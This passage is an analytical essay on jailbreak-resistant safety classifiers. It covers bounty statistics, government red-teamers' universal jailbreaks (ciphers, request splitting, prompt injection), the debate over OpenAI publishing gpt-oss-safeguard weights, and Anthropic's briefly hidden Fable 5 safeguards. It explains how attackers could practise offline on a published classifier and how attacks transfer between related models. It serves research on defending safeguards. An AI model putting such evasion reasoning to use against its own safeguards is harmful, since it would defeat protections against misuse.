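The final system's rate is a little over a quarter of the old design's, but it is based on a single weakness. The intervals are calculated by assuming that weaknesses follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a constant average rate. For the final system, the upper limit corresponds to a true average of 5.57 weaknesses in 198,000 queries. If the average were that high, testers would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit corresponds to an average of 0.025, at which they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by the number of queries gives the interval in the table.

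The intervals for the old and final systems overlap between 1.00 and 2.81, so both could have the same true rate, but a direct comparison is more informative than checking for overlap. Testers found 14 weaknesses in the two systems together, and the final system received about 22% of the queries. If the systems were equally strong, we would expect about three of the 14 to be in the final one, and the chance of finding one or none there would be about 15%. The result is weak evidence that the final system is stronger, but chance could also explain it.

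The evidence of improvement is somewhat stronger for the three newer systems combined, all of which judge the answer in the context of the prompt. Testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If all the systems were equally strong, the newer ones would do at least this well by chance about 4 or 5% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence if the decision to combine the systems was made after seeing the results.

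These calculations probably understate the uncertainty. One skilled participant can find several related weaknesses, and those discoveries are not independent. Queries also take different amounts of effort. The final system received about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so some participants were presumably using scripts.

Anthropic also changed the bounty for the two-stage and final systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and shifted the rewards toward attacks that answered more questions in more detail. The samples and rewards should have made testers more effective, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are. The new questions could have made those systems look either weaker or stronger. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old design to Sonnet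 4.5 in the final system, although the researchers argue that the classifier matters most.

Cunningham and colleagues also point to the time it took to find a weakness. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, and it took 100 hours. The final system's only high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four systems. Comparing minimum times is weak evidence, because the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time even when the systems are equally strong. The two-stage system's five weaknesses took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one in the final system.

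The study does support a more modest conclusion. Anthropic greatly reduced both the cost of its classifiers and their refusals of ordinary requests, and the bounty produced no evidence that this made the system easier to break. That may be the more important finding for a developer deciding whether to run classifiers on all of its traffic.

### What experts and government testers found

In the bounty for the two-stage system, participants sent 569,000 queries, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't report how many red-teamers took part or how long the work took. The system was therefore vulnerable to universal jailbreaks during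 the bounty, although no participant submitted one.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of work with the two institutes. They tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were released. They found prompt injection vulnerabilities, which Anthropic patched. They also got past the classifiers by using ciphers and by breaking requests into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic responded by improving its filters and its detection of disguised content.

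One universal jailbreak hid the harmful exchange in a way that existing detection methods did not recognize. Anthropic concluded that blocking only this attack would leave the same opening for others, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. The company did not describe the new architecture at the time, but the exchange classifier it published a few months later addresses the same general problem of disguised conversations. More recently, the institutes built a system that automatically improves a weak attack until it becomes a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it wrote about the collaboration in September 2025.

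The institutes had far more help than a bounty participant. Anthropic gave them prototypes before release, unprotected versions of the models, and internal documents that included known weaknesses and the specific requests the classifiers should block. The institutes could see the classifier's score while they attacked, so they could tell whether a change to a prompt had brought them closer to success. During critical phases, they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic considers bounties and expert teams complementary because a bounty produces many varied reports, while specialists can use deep technical knowledge to find subtle weaknesses.

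Anthropic's own account shows that outside experts found serious weaknesses both before and after release, and that at least one of their findings changed the design of the system. It doesn't give the number of weaknesses, the hours of testing or the time from discovery to repair, and it can't show how quickly an expert would succeed without the inside information.

UK AISI has had similar success against OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that obtained prohibited content on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model worked on a task over many turns. UK AISI and OpenAI did several rounds of testing and repair on GPT-5.6. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the attacks seemed to leave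 the model's abilities intact.

OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. UK AISI found these jailbreaks despite the 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search, which is the strongest evidence here that developers can repair one attack after another and still leave others to be found. UK AISI could read the exact policies and the safety classifier's reasoning, so an outsider would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. The results also concern cybersecurity, where OpenAI allows a lot of legitimate work that resembles an attack, so they don't measure how easily someone could get help with a biological weapon.

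### When testers find nothing

If testers make a large number of attempts and all of them fail, the upper 95% limit on the true success rate is about three divided by the number of attempts. No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final system in 198,000 queries, even at half detail. The limit is therefore about one in 66,000 queries, or one for every 580 hours of similar work.

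"Similar work" is a demanding condition, because a limit calculated from one group's failures doesn't carry over to another group with better methods. The same rule would give the two-stage system a limit of about one universal jailbreak in 190,000 queries, using the stricter threshold of full detail. That may have been a reasonable estimate for bounty participants, but experts with automated tools found several universal jailbreaks by searching in a different way, not by sending more queries of the same kind.

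The 1,736 hours spent on the final system are roughly ten months of full-time work for one person. The need for that much work should discourage a casual attacker who hopes to succeed in an evening. It is much less reassuring about a government or a well-funded criminal group, which could employ several specialists for a year. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants in their bounty were paid once they reached half detail, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack.

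Astra's tests illustrate how much a red team's findings depend on who does the testing. The four private firms hired for that release found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, while the company's own staff found new jailbreaks. OpenAI counted a firm's jailbreak only if it produced prohibited help while preserving the model's ability to do the task. The staff could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, while the firms received feedback on which stage had blocked them. OpenAI does not say which of the staff's jailbreaks would have met its criteria, or whether it had already repaired those weaknesses when the firms began.

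AI developers have no common standard for counting jailbreaks. Anthropic grades answers to a fixed set of questions, while OpenAI gives a lot of weight to whether a model can still complete security tasks under the jailbreak. A report of "no universal jailbreaks" from one company therefore can't be compared directly with the same report from the other. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a shared system for rating jailbreaks.

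## The main views on publishing a classifier

The three researchers who commented on the release to Nolan in November 2025 all accepted that publishing a classifier could help attackers, but they differed on how much this matters. Vasilios Mavroudis expects open study of defenses to make them stronger over time. David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at the research institute Mila in Montreal, warned that publication would make it easier for attackers to develop bypasses. Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers might as well have a tool that stops the others.

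### Scrutiny and access

Mavroudis expects "short-term pain" followed by defenses that are hard to get around. In the short term, OpenAI's other safeguards limit what an attacker can do with a weakness in one classifier, while outside researchers can look for the same weaknesses and repair them. Because they have the weights, researchers can study why a prompt fooled the model, retrain a copy to resist it, and check that the copy still labels ordinary content correctly. Nolan suggests that this might make the model more resistant to prompt injection without making it worse at classifying content.

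OpenAI and ROOST put more weight on access. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in ROOST's announcement that safety tools should be available for everyone to "study, modify and reuse". ROOST argues that closed systems concentrate risk, and that decisions about online safety affect millions of people who can't see how the technology works. Adopters of gpt-oss-safeguard write their own policies, so they can use the model without accepting OpenAI's rules. ROOST also set up a community where researchers and moderation teams could share test results, and planned a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face for December 2025.

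Computer security has a longer record of the effects of openness. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. An attacker can still find the flaw if the system is hidden, but open discussion pushes the owner to repair it and teaches other designers to avoid it.

Hall and colleagues' main example is anonymized data. Companies and governments used to publish sensitive datasets, believing that anonymization protected the people in them. Some experts had doubts, but organizations took the risk more seriously only after researchers identified people in data from sources such as AOL and Netflix. A published attack on gpt-oss-safeguard might similarly persuade adopters to add other protections when a general warning would not. Hall and colleagues add that nobody could take back the data already released,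 and the same is true of model weights.

OpenAI may also have published for commercial reasons. Nolan reports suspicions that it wanted to reduce Anthropic's lead among business customers, who tend to see Claude's guardrails as stronger. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, the law professor Peter Swire treats competitive advantage and security as largely independent reasons for disclosure. On that view, a commercial motive would not show whether the release helped or harmed security.

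### Why private practice helps attackers

Krueger told Nolan that publication would make it easier to bypass "the classifiers and other similar safeguards". His warning therefore covers classifiers that companies keep private as well as the one OpenAI published. In his quoted remarks, he does not say that OpenAI should have withheld the models, and he acknowledges that publication can also help defenders.

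An attacker learns little from a ChatGPT refusal, because any of several layers could have caused it, and OpenAI can learn from the failed attempt. An attacker who downloads the classifier can see its label and reasoning every time, repeat a test exactly, and fail without consequence.

Suppose that one in 1,000 wordings of a prohibited request gets past a service's classifier, and that the service bans an account after 20 flagged attempts. Someone who tries wordings at random has about a 2% chance of success before the ban. If the attacker can download a similar classifier with the same failure rate, they can use a program to test 100,000 wordings on it without risking a ban, and about 100 will get past it. If one in ten of those also gets past the service's classifier, the attacker has about an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

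The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent. But it shows that attackers can benefit from a published classifier that is only loosely related to the private one. Most of the attacks they practice on it can fail on the real service, as long as those attacks succeed much more often than random guesses.

Defenders can run the same private tests, but their job is harder because they have to find and repair nearly every weakness, while an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers can also keep practicing on old copies of the classifier after a repair.

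### Stopping the less determined

Trager agrees that a published classifier gives attackers a chance to learn, but his argument is about what they could do without one. He told Nolan that "we recently came across a method" that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards around 95% of the time, although nobody had been looking for one. The article doesn't describe the method, name the models or explain what counted as a bypass, so the figure is only Trager's statement as of November 2025. The figure also predates the safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Astra.

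If determined attackers already succeed 95% of the time, studying a published classifier can raise their success rate by at most five percentage points. The benefit of stopping everyone else could be much larger. For example, a small service might receive 1,000 prohibited requests, 10 from determined attackers and 990 from people who will give up after one failure. A free classifier that stops 80% of the second group would block 792 requests. Even if publication raised the determined attackers' success rate to 100%, that would add only 0.5 successful requests on average.

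Counting requests is a poor guide when a single success could help someone build a weapon, though it makes sense for a forum that wants fewer cheat advertisements. Trager also leaves out people between the two groups, who would fail against a hidden classifier but succeed after practicing on a public one or copying a prompt from someone who had practiced.

Trager and Mavroudis both favor publication, but their arguments rest on conflicting assumptions. Mavroudis relies on OpenAI's other layers to contain the damage, while Trager assumes that determined attackers already get past all of them. The better those layers work, the more an attacker could gain from a classifier to practice on, and the weaker Trager's argument becomes. If the layers work badly, OpenAI has less protection during the period of short-term pain. Publication could be right in either case, but the two arguments can't both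 fully apply to the same attackers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers debated how much of a defense to keep secret long before AI. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Users rely instead on a key, a small piece of secret information they can change at any time. Kerckhoffs's principle, as people now state it, is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

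*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) illustrates the difference between hiding a method and hiding a key with a simple cipher that turns letters into numbers. The method is to number the alphabet in order, and the key is the number assigned to A. This cipher is weak because an enemy can try all 26 keys, but modern ciphers have far too many keys for any known computer to try them all. If an enemy steals a key, the users choose another. If their security depended on hiding the method and an enemy learned it, they would have to invent a new cipher and get it to everyone who used the old one.

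Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They advise researchers who test a defense to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives a practical reason for this caution. An insider could leak a private model, or someone could recover it from a device that runs it.

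Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what designers should assume and doesn't require them to publish anything, though people often cite it in favor of publication. A developer could follow it by giving red teams the weights and policies and fixing the flaws they find, while keeping everything private. OpenAI did part of this when it let UK AISI read its exact policies and its classifier's reasoning. Hall and colleagues also accept that hiding a well-built system can make attacks harder, and they object mainly to secrecy as the chief protection. So the case for publishing weights also depends on the claim that outsiders will find or build things that a company and its invited testers would not.

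### Whether a classifier has a key

The weakest part of the comparison with ciphers is the key. A developer can't easily replace a classifier's weights, because it has to train and test a new version, which may share some of the old one's weaknesses.

Researchers have tried to give image classifiers a real key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defense that assumes the attacker knows the whole design except a secret key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a system that uses a key to alter each image just before classification. But even when a system is designed around a key, the defender has to retrain the model to change the key.

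The policy that a developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard is a more convenient secret because the developer can rewrite it in minutes. However, the developer can't pick a new policy at random, as it could a cipher key, because the policy still has to prohibit the same harmful uses, such as getting help with toxins. An attacker can therefore guess much of it. A prompt injection that makes the classifier ignore its policy may also work whatever the policy contains.

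For classifiers that produce a score, the threshold is even easier to change, but there are few useful settings. Suppose a developer lowers the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. A prompt that scores 0.1 will pass under both settings, but the lower threshold will block more harmless requests. An attacker who can practice on a copy of the classifier can aim for a very low score without needing to know the exact threshold.

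A second, private classifier is probably the best substitute for a key. Attackers can't test prompts against it on their own computers, and it may catch prompts that get past the published one. It only partly meets the two conditions of Carlini and colleagues, because a replacement takes time to train and attackers can learn something from each query, though account bans limit how many queries they can make.

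Hall and colleagues point to another difference between AI and traditional security. People tend to game a measure once they know that important decisions depend on it, so an AI system may become less useful when its developer reveals what it measures. The researchers know of no good parallel in security research. Publishing the description of a sound cipher does not weaken it, but a classifier may become less accurate once people who want to evade it learn how it classifies inputs.

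### When secrecy helps the defender

Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to explain why military planners value secrecy while many computer security experts dismiss it. He compared a secret defense to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder, but others will soon learn to walk around it. Secrecy therefore loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned.

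In one of his examples, hackers can attack a program by 12 routes, and the designer has set traps on 11 of them that make the program freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy will probably ruin it, but with many copies the hacker can keep trying until one route works.

The security researcher Dave Aitel objected in a mailing list post, *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, because someone who controls it can always return it to an earlier state. Swire had replied that an attacker may not be able to do this when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel considered such cases rare, but they are normal for AI models that a company runs on its own servers. Bans make it harder to attack ChatGPT repeatedly, so its hidden defenses keep some of the advantage that a downloaded classifier lacks.

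Swire also distinguishes pits from hidden cameras. An intruder who falls into a pit finds out where it is, but may walk past a camera without noticing. OpenAI's delayed checks and account reviews resemble cameras, because a user may not know which message led to a ban. Secrecy should therefore protect them longer than it protects a filter that visibly blocks a request.

Swire later developed these ideas into a framework that classifies disclosures by how much they help each side. The table uses the four categories in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article, and adds what each would mean for a classifier.

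| Category | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Meaning for a published classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Attackers learn little, while researchers improve the classifier and more companies use it |
| Information sharing | High | High | Both sides gain a lot |
| Military | High | Low | Attackers learn a lot, while outsiders add little to the defense |
| Public domain | Low | Low | Both sides already knew most of it |

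Trager thinks determined attackers gain little from the release, which puts it in the open source category. Krueger's remark that it can help both attackers and defenders fits the information sharing category. Mavroudis seems to expect the release to start as information sharing and move toward open source as the defenses improve.

The category may also depend on whose security is at stake. Swire concludes that disclosure does more for defenders when a system has many independent users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make every user install a repair. The companies that download gpt-oss-safeguard fit this description well. OpenAI can repair its own service centrally and choose which testers see the details, which is closer to the military case. The release could therefore help adopters while making ChatGPT somewhat easier to attack.

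The framework can't show how large either effect is. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised an early version but called it "semi-mathematical", because it ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers. Aitel was harsher, complaining that nobody could test its claims.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, expressed the tradeoff mathematically in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He started from a standard model of software testing. In that model, after t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour of similar testing will reveal a weakness is about K/t, where K depends on the original quality of the software.

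Suppose that closing a system makes weaknesses five times harder to find. With K equal to 1, after 1,000 hours of testing on an open system, attackers have a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per hour of finding a weakness. On a closed system, the same testing is only as effective as 200 hours on an open one, so an attacker with open access would have a chance of 1 in 200 per hour. But the closed system also slows the attacker to a fifth of the speed, so the chance is again 1 in 1,000. Openness helps testers and attackers equally, and the effects cancel out.

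Anderson's result holds only if a system has many independent weaknesses, which people find at random and repair immediately. He saw it as a way to identify the conditions that favor one side, and didn't claim that it describes real systems.

OpenAI's situation differs from the model because its staff already have full access to their own classifiers. Publication therefore speeds up outside attackers but not internal testing, so any benefit to the defense has to come from additional testers. That benefit can be large. Anderson describes commercial products that dozens of employees work on first, before tens of thousands of outside testers soon contribute far more. Whether publishing gpt-oss-safeguard helps defenders more than attackers depends on how many outsiders study it and whether OpenAI acts on what they report.

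### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreement comes down to four questions, most of which evidence could help answer:

- How much can attackers learn about private safeguards from the published classifier? Krueger's broader warning depends on attacks transferring to similar systems. If almost none do, the release poses little risk to ChatGPT, however easily attackers can fool the published model.
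- Do the layers fail together? Mavroudis's short-term argument requires other layers to catch what one classifier misses. Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs, whose designs stayed fairly obscure for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
- How quickly do repairs follow? Scrutiny helps only if someone acts on the findings before attackers do. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time it received a report of them. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because vulnerabilities in both are difficult to fix.
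- Who adopts the classifier without the other layers? Trager's argument depends on developers using it to stop less determined attackers, but some of them may have little else in place when a determined one arrives. Wide adoption also has a cost apart from security, according to the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who fears that it could entrench OpenAI's view of what counts as safe.

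## How much a published classifier reveals about the private safeguards

Krueger's warning is about the classifiers that AI developers keep private, so how much it matters depends on how much gpt-oss-safeguard reveals about them. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, which is related to Safety Reasoner, but did not publish Safety Reasoner itself, the fast topical classifier that runs before it, or the full text of OpenAI's policies. Someone attacking ChatGPT can run the published model as often as they like, but they have to guess how often its mistakes match those of the models OpenAI uses.

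### What a developer can disclose

Some disclosures about a safeguard help attackers far more than others. If a company reveals only that a classifier checks its model's answers, an attacker learns that a refusal may not come from the model. A description of the design also reveals which checks a request has to pass and in what order. The policy text shows which content the company allows and prohibits, which matters mostly for borderline requests because anyone can guess that help with nerve gas is prohibited.

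An attacker with only these details still has to try a particular wording on the live service to find out whether it works. With the weights, they could find out without using the service, at least for the classifier the weights belong to. The weights also make other details more useful, since knowing that the threshold is 0.8 helps little if an attacker can't calculate the score that the company compares with it. The training data would show which disguises the classifier has already learned to recognize, and an outsider could use it to train a rough copy.

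The table compares what the two companies have made public about their safeguards against misuse.

| What a developer can disclose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Named its main layers | Named its main layers |
| Design | Published an outline of each layer | Published detailed methods and test results |
| Policy text | Published sample policies but kept its full internal ones | Published constitutions from its research |
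| Weights | Published those of a relative of Safety Reasoner | Kept them private |
| Thresholds | Gave none in its technical report | Published its method for choosing them |
| Training data | Kept it private | Explained how it generates the data |

Anthropic has explained more than OpenAI about how its classifiers work, but OpenAI has published a classifier that people can run. Sharma and colleagues give the loss function used in training and print their chemical weapons constitution in an appendix. Anthropic's 2026 paper includes the formula that combines the probe's score with the second classifier's.

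Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the improved 2025 system by trying many combinations for the input and output classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the classifiers to add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Someone with the weights could repeat much of this calculation, because WildChat is public, but someone without them couldn't work out the thresholds from the method alone.

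In a footnote, the researchers write that they omit certain details "to preserve system security", without identifying them. The constitution that Anthropic uses in its products may also differ from the printed one. An outsider could follow the published method to train a similar classifier, but it would start from a different model and learn from different examples, so the outsider wouldn't know how closely it resembled Anthropic's. gpt-oss-safeguard saves an attacker the work of training a classifier, and it comes from OpenAI, which also built the corresponding private classifier.

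A company can also disclose more to some readers than to others, as both companies did with government testers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic refers readers to an August risk report that discusses its safeguards in depth, and the public file of that report has "Redacted" in its name. Selective disclosure lets a company get expert criticism without giving potential attackers the same details, but the public has to trust the company's choice of experts and its account of what they found.

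### Attacking a design that is public

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty knew the system's architecture, yet none of them found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also report that the successful attacks did not include some well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers.

This is evidence that a company can describe such a design without giving attackers a universal jailbreak, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when attackers know its design. But the prototype was too strict for a real product, and a more lenient system with the same design might have failed. The study also had no comparison group without the description, so it can't show whether knowing the architecture made participants faster.

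Sharma and colleagues later tested their improved classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. They designed some of these attempts specifically to get past classifiers. About 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and fewer than 5% with them. The result is more impressive because the people who built the test knew the system's design thoroughly. However, they prepared the attempts in advance, whereas a real attacker could adjust a prompt after every failure.

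Neither result helps to predict what would happen if Anthropic published the classifier's weights. Bounty participants had to send every attempt to Anthropic's service, and they got limited feedback about why it failed. With the weights, they could have calculated the classifier's exact score for each version of a prompt and seen which changes lowered it. Searching that way may take far fewer hours, so the 4,720 hours they spent can't be used to estimate how long it would take.

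UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 are closer to the case of a published classifier, because the institute could read the safety classifier's reasoning, as anyone can with gpt-oss-safeguard. Its testers often found universal jailbreaks within hours. But they were specialists attacking cybersecurity safeguards, so their extra access may explain only part of the difference from Anthropic's bounty.

### Similar scores, unknown overlap

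OpenAI compared the published models with Safety Reasoner in October 2025. In the hardest test, a model received several internal policies at once and had to apply them all to the same text. One wrong label made the whole answer count as wrong. The other two tests used F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that violate the policy) and recall (the share of violations that the classifier catches).

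| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The last row shows the general-purpose model that OpenAI trained to make the larger classifier. Training on classification closed about 70% of the gap between its score and Safety Reasoner's on the first test. On the moderation set, which OpenAI released in 2022, the three classifiers score almost the same, and OpenAI doesn't consider the 0.1-point difference statistically significant.

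These scores show that the published models are good substitutes for Safety Reasoner for labeling content. An attacker, however, needs them to make the same mistakes as Safety Reasoner. Suppose two classifiers each catch 80 of 100 prohibited requests. If both miss the same 20, every request that gets past one will also get past the other. If they miss 20 entirely different requests, none will, even though the classifiers are just as accurate as in the first case.

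OpenAI's figures put only loose limits on how often the published model and Safety Reasoner are wrong on the same items. On the first test, the published model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, was wrong on 53.7% of items and Safety Reasoner on 47.8%. These add up to 101.5%, so both models must have been wrong on at least 1.5% of items. They were both wrong on at most 47.8%, which would happen if the published model failed on every item that Safety Reasoner got wrong. So when the published model is wrong, the chance that Safety Reasoner is also wrong could be anywhere from about 3% to 89%. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be 47.8%.

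The F1 scores reveal even less. A classifier with 90% precision and 77% recall has the same F1, about 83%, as one with 77% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses more than twice as many violations. An attacker cares only about the violations a classifier misses, while all of these scores also count harmless texts it flags by mistake.

OpenAI could narrow the range by also publishing the share of prohibited texts that both models labeled as safe. That figure would still describe only ordinary test items. People who search for a classifier's weaknesses choose unusual wordings, and two models that agree on ordinary content may disagree on those.

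### Whether related models share mistakes

Research on language models gives some reason to expect overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In its largest comparison, of 349 models, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. In another comparison, two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

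That measure works best for questions with several wrong answers. A classifier that labels content as safe or unsafe can give only one wrong answer for each item, so two classifiers that both fail on an item always agree. An attacker cares about how often they fail on the same item.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar models are after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. For example, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The researchers found that more capable models are more similar even after this correction, especially models trained to follow instructions. If the same holds for classifiers, an attack developed on OpenAI's published model has some chance of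 working on another company's private one.

But classifiers built on the same model don't necessarily have the same weaknesses. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with other classifiers that use its underlying model, gpt-oss-20b. One of them matched gpt-oss-safeguard on one kind of attack, with both catching 88.9%, but it caught 77.5% of another kind while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 90.0%. A simple judge that used gpt-oss-20b caught only 36.1% of a third kind, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 88.9%. Extra training and different instructions can evidently change what a model misses. Even the classifiers with equal rates may have missed different attacks.

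Safety Reasoner may differ more from gpt-oss-safeguard than these models differ from one another, because OpenAI's technical report doesn't identify the model Safety Reasoner started from. But OpenAI trained both in similar ways to apply written policies, and some requests are probably hard for any classifier. Their errors therefore probably overlap more than they would by chance, but the research doesn't show by how much.

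There is little direct evidence on how well attacks transfer between complete sets of safeguards. In *STACK* (2025), researchers built a safeguard pipeline and prepared an attack mainly on a stand-in for it, with limited access to the pipeline itself. The attack succeeded 33% of the time. This shows that transfer is possible, but the rate doesn't predict how often it would work on ChatGPT, because OpenAI's products use other models and policies and OpenAI can ban accounts.

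There appears to be no public test of whether attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard transfer to OpenAI's products. OpenAI's technical report doesn't include one. The company has both models, so it could run such a test and reveal nothing about Safety Reasoner except a few percentages.

The test would also need to measure how often the private classifier, Safety Reasoner, passes requests that the published one blocks, because the transfer rate alone doesn't show whether the published model helps an attacker. Suppose red teamers write 1,000 disguised requests that should all be blocked, and the published classifier passes 100 of them. If Safety Reasoner passes 10 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900, an attacker who picks requests at random gets past it 2% of the time. An attacker who sends only requests that the published model passed succeeds 10% of the time, five times as often. If Safety Reasoner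 instead passes 10 of the 100 and 90 of the other 900, the transfer rate is still 10%, but requests picked at random also succeed 10% of the time, so the published model gives the attacker no useful information.

### The safeguards Anthropic hid

Anthropic also tried not telling users whether a safeguard had acted on their request. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology that openly switched users to a weaker model. But it limited the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing specialized chips or building the systems that train large models, without telling users when it did so.

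Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a paragraph of a 319-page system card. The software developer Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Readers of the system card therefore knew that the safeguard existed, what it covered and roughly how it worked, but they couldn't tell whether a poor answer was deliberate.

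Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Many thought a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same work.

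Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. Willison quoted the company's explanation in a second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," Anthropic wrote, adding that this takes time. It said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this the wrong tradeoff and apologized.

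If Fable 5 shows a notice whenever it switches to a weaker model, someone can reword a blocked request until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, the classifier has to block a wide range of similar wordings, including some from people with harmless projects. Without a notice, users can't easily tell which rewording worked, so the company can block a narrower range.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might experience more false positives with the visible version while the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, explains that the company prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and would improve precision later. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false positives, so outsiders can't judge how much accuracy it lost by making the safeguards visible.

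Comparing the two versions by their number of false positives would also leave out how much harm each false positive did. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request, use another model or complain, while someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer might spend days looking for an error in their own work. The hidden safeguard may have affected fewer harmless requests but done more damage to each affected user.

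Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the risk that foreign adversaries would use the model to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic had accepted from the start that people could probe its safeguards in those two areas, even though a successful attack there could be far more dangerous. It hid the other safeguards more because of the launch schedule than because it believed safeguards generally need secrecy.

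The episode supports Krueger's view that feedback helps attackers, since Anthropic designed its safeguards differently when it expected people to probe them. A notice from Fable 5 reveals one decision by the real system, and Anthropic can see which account received it. An attacker can get unlimited decisions, with reasons, from gpt-oss-safeguard, but that model is only related to the system the attacker wants to defeat. It is the better tool for probing ChatGPT's defenses if it makes mostly the same mistakes as that system; otherwise, the attacker will learn more from ChatGPT's own refusals.

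## Whether the layers fail separately

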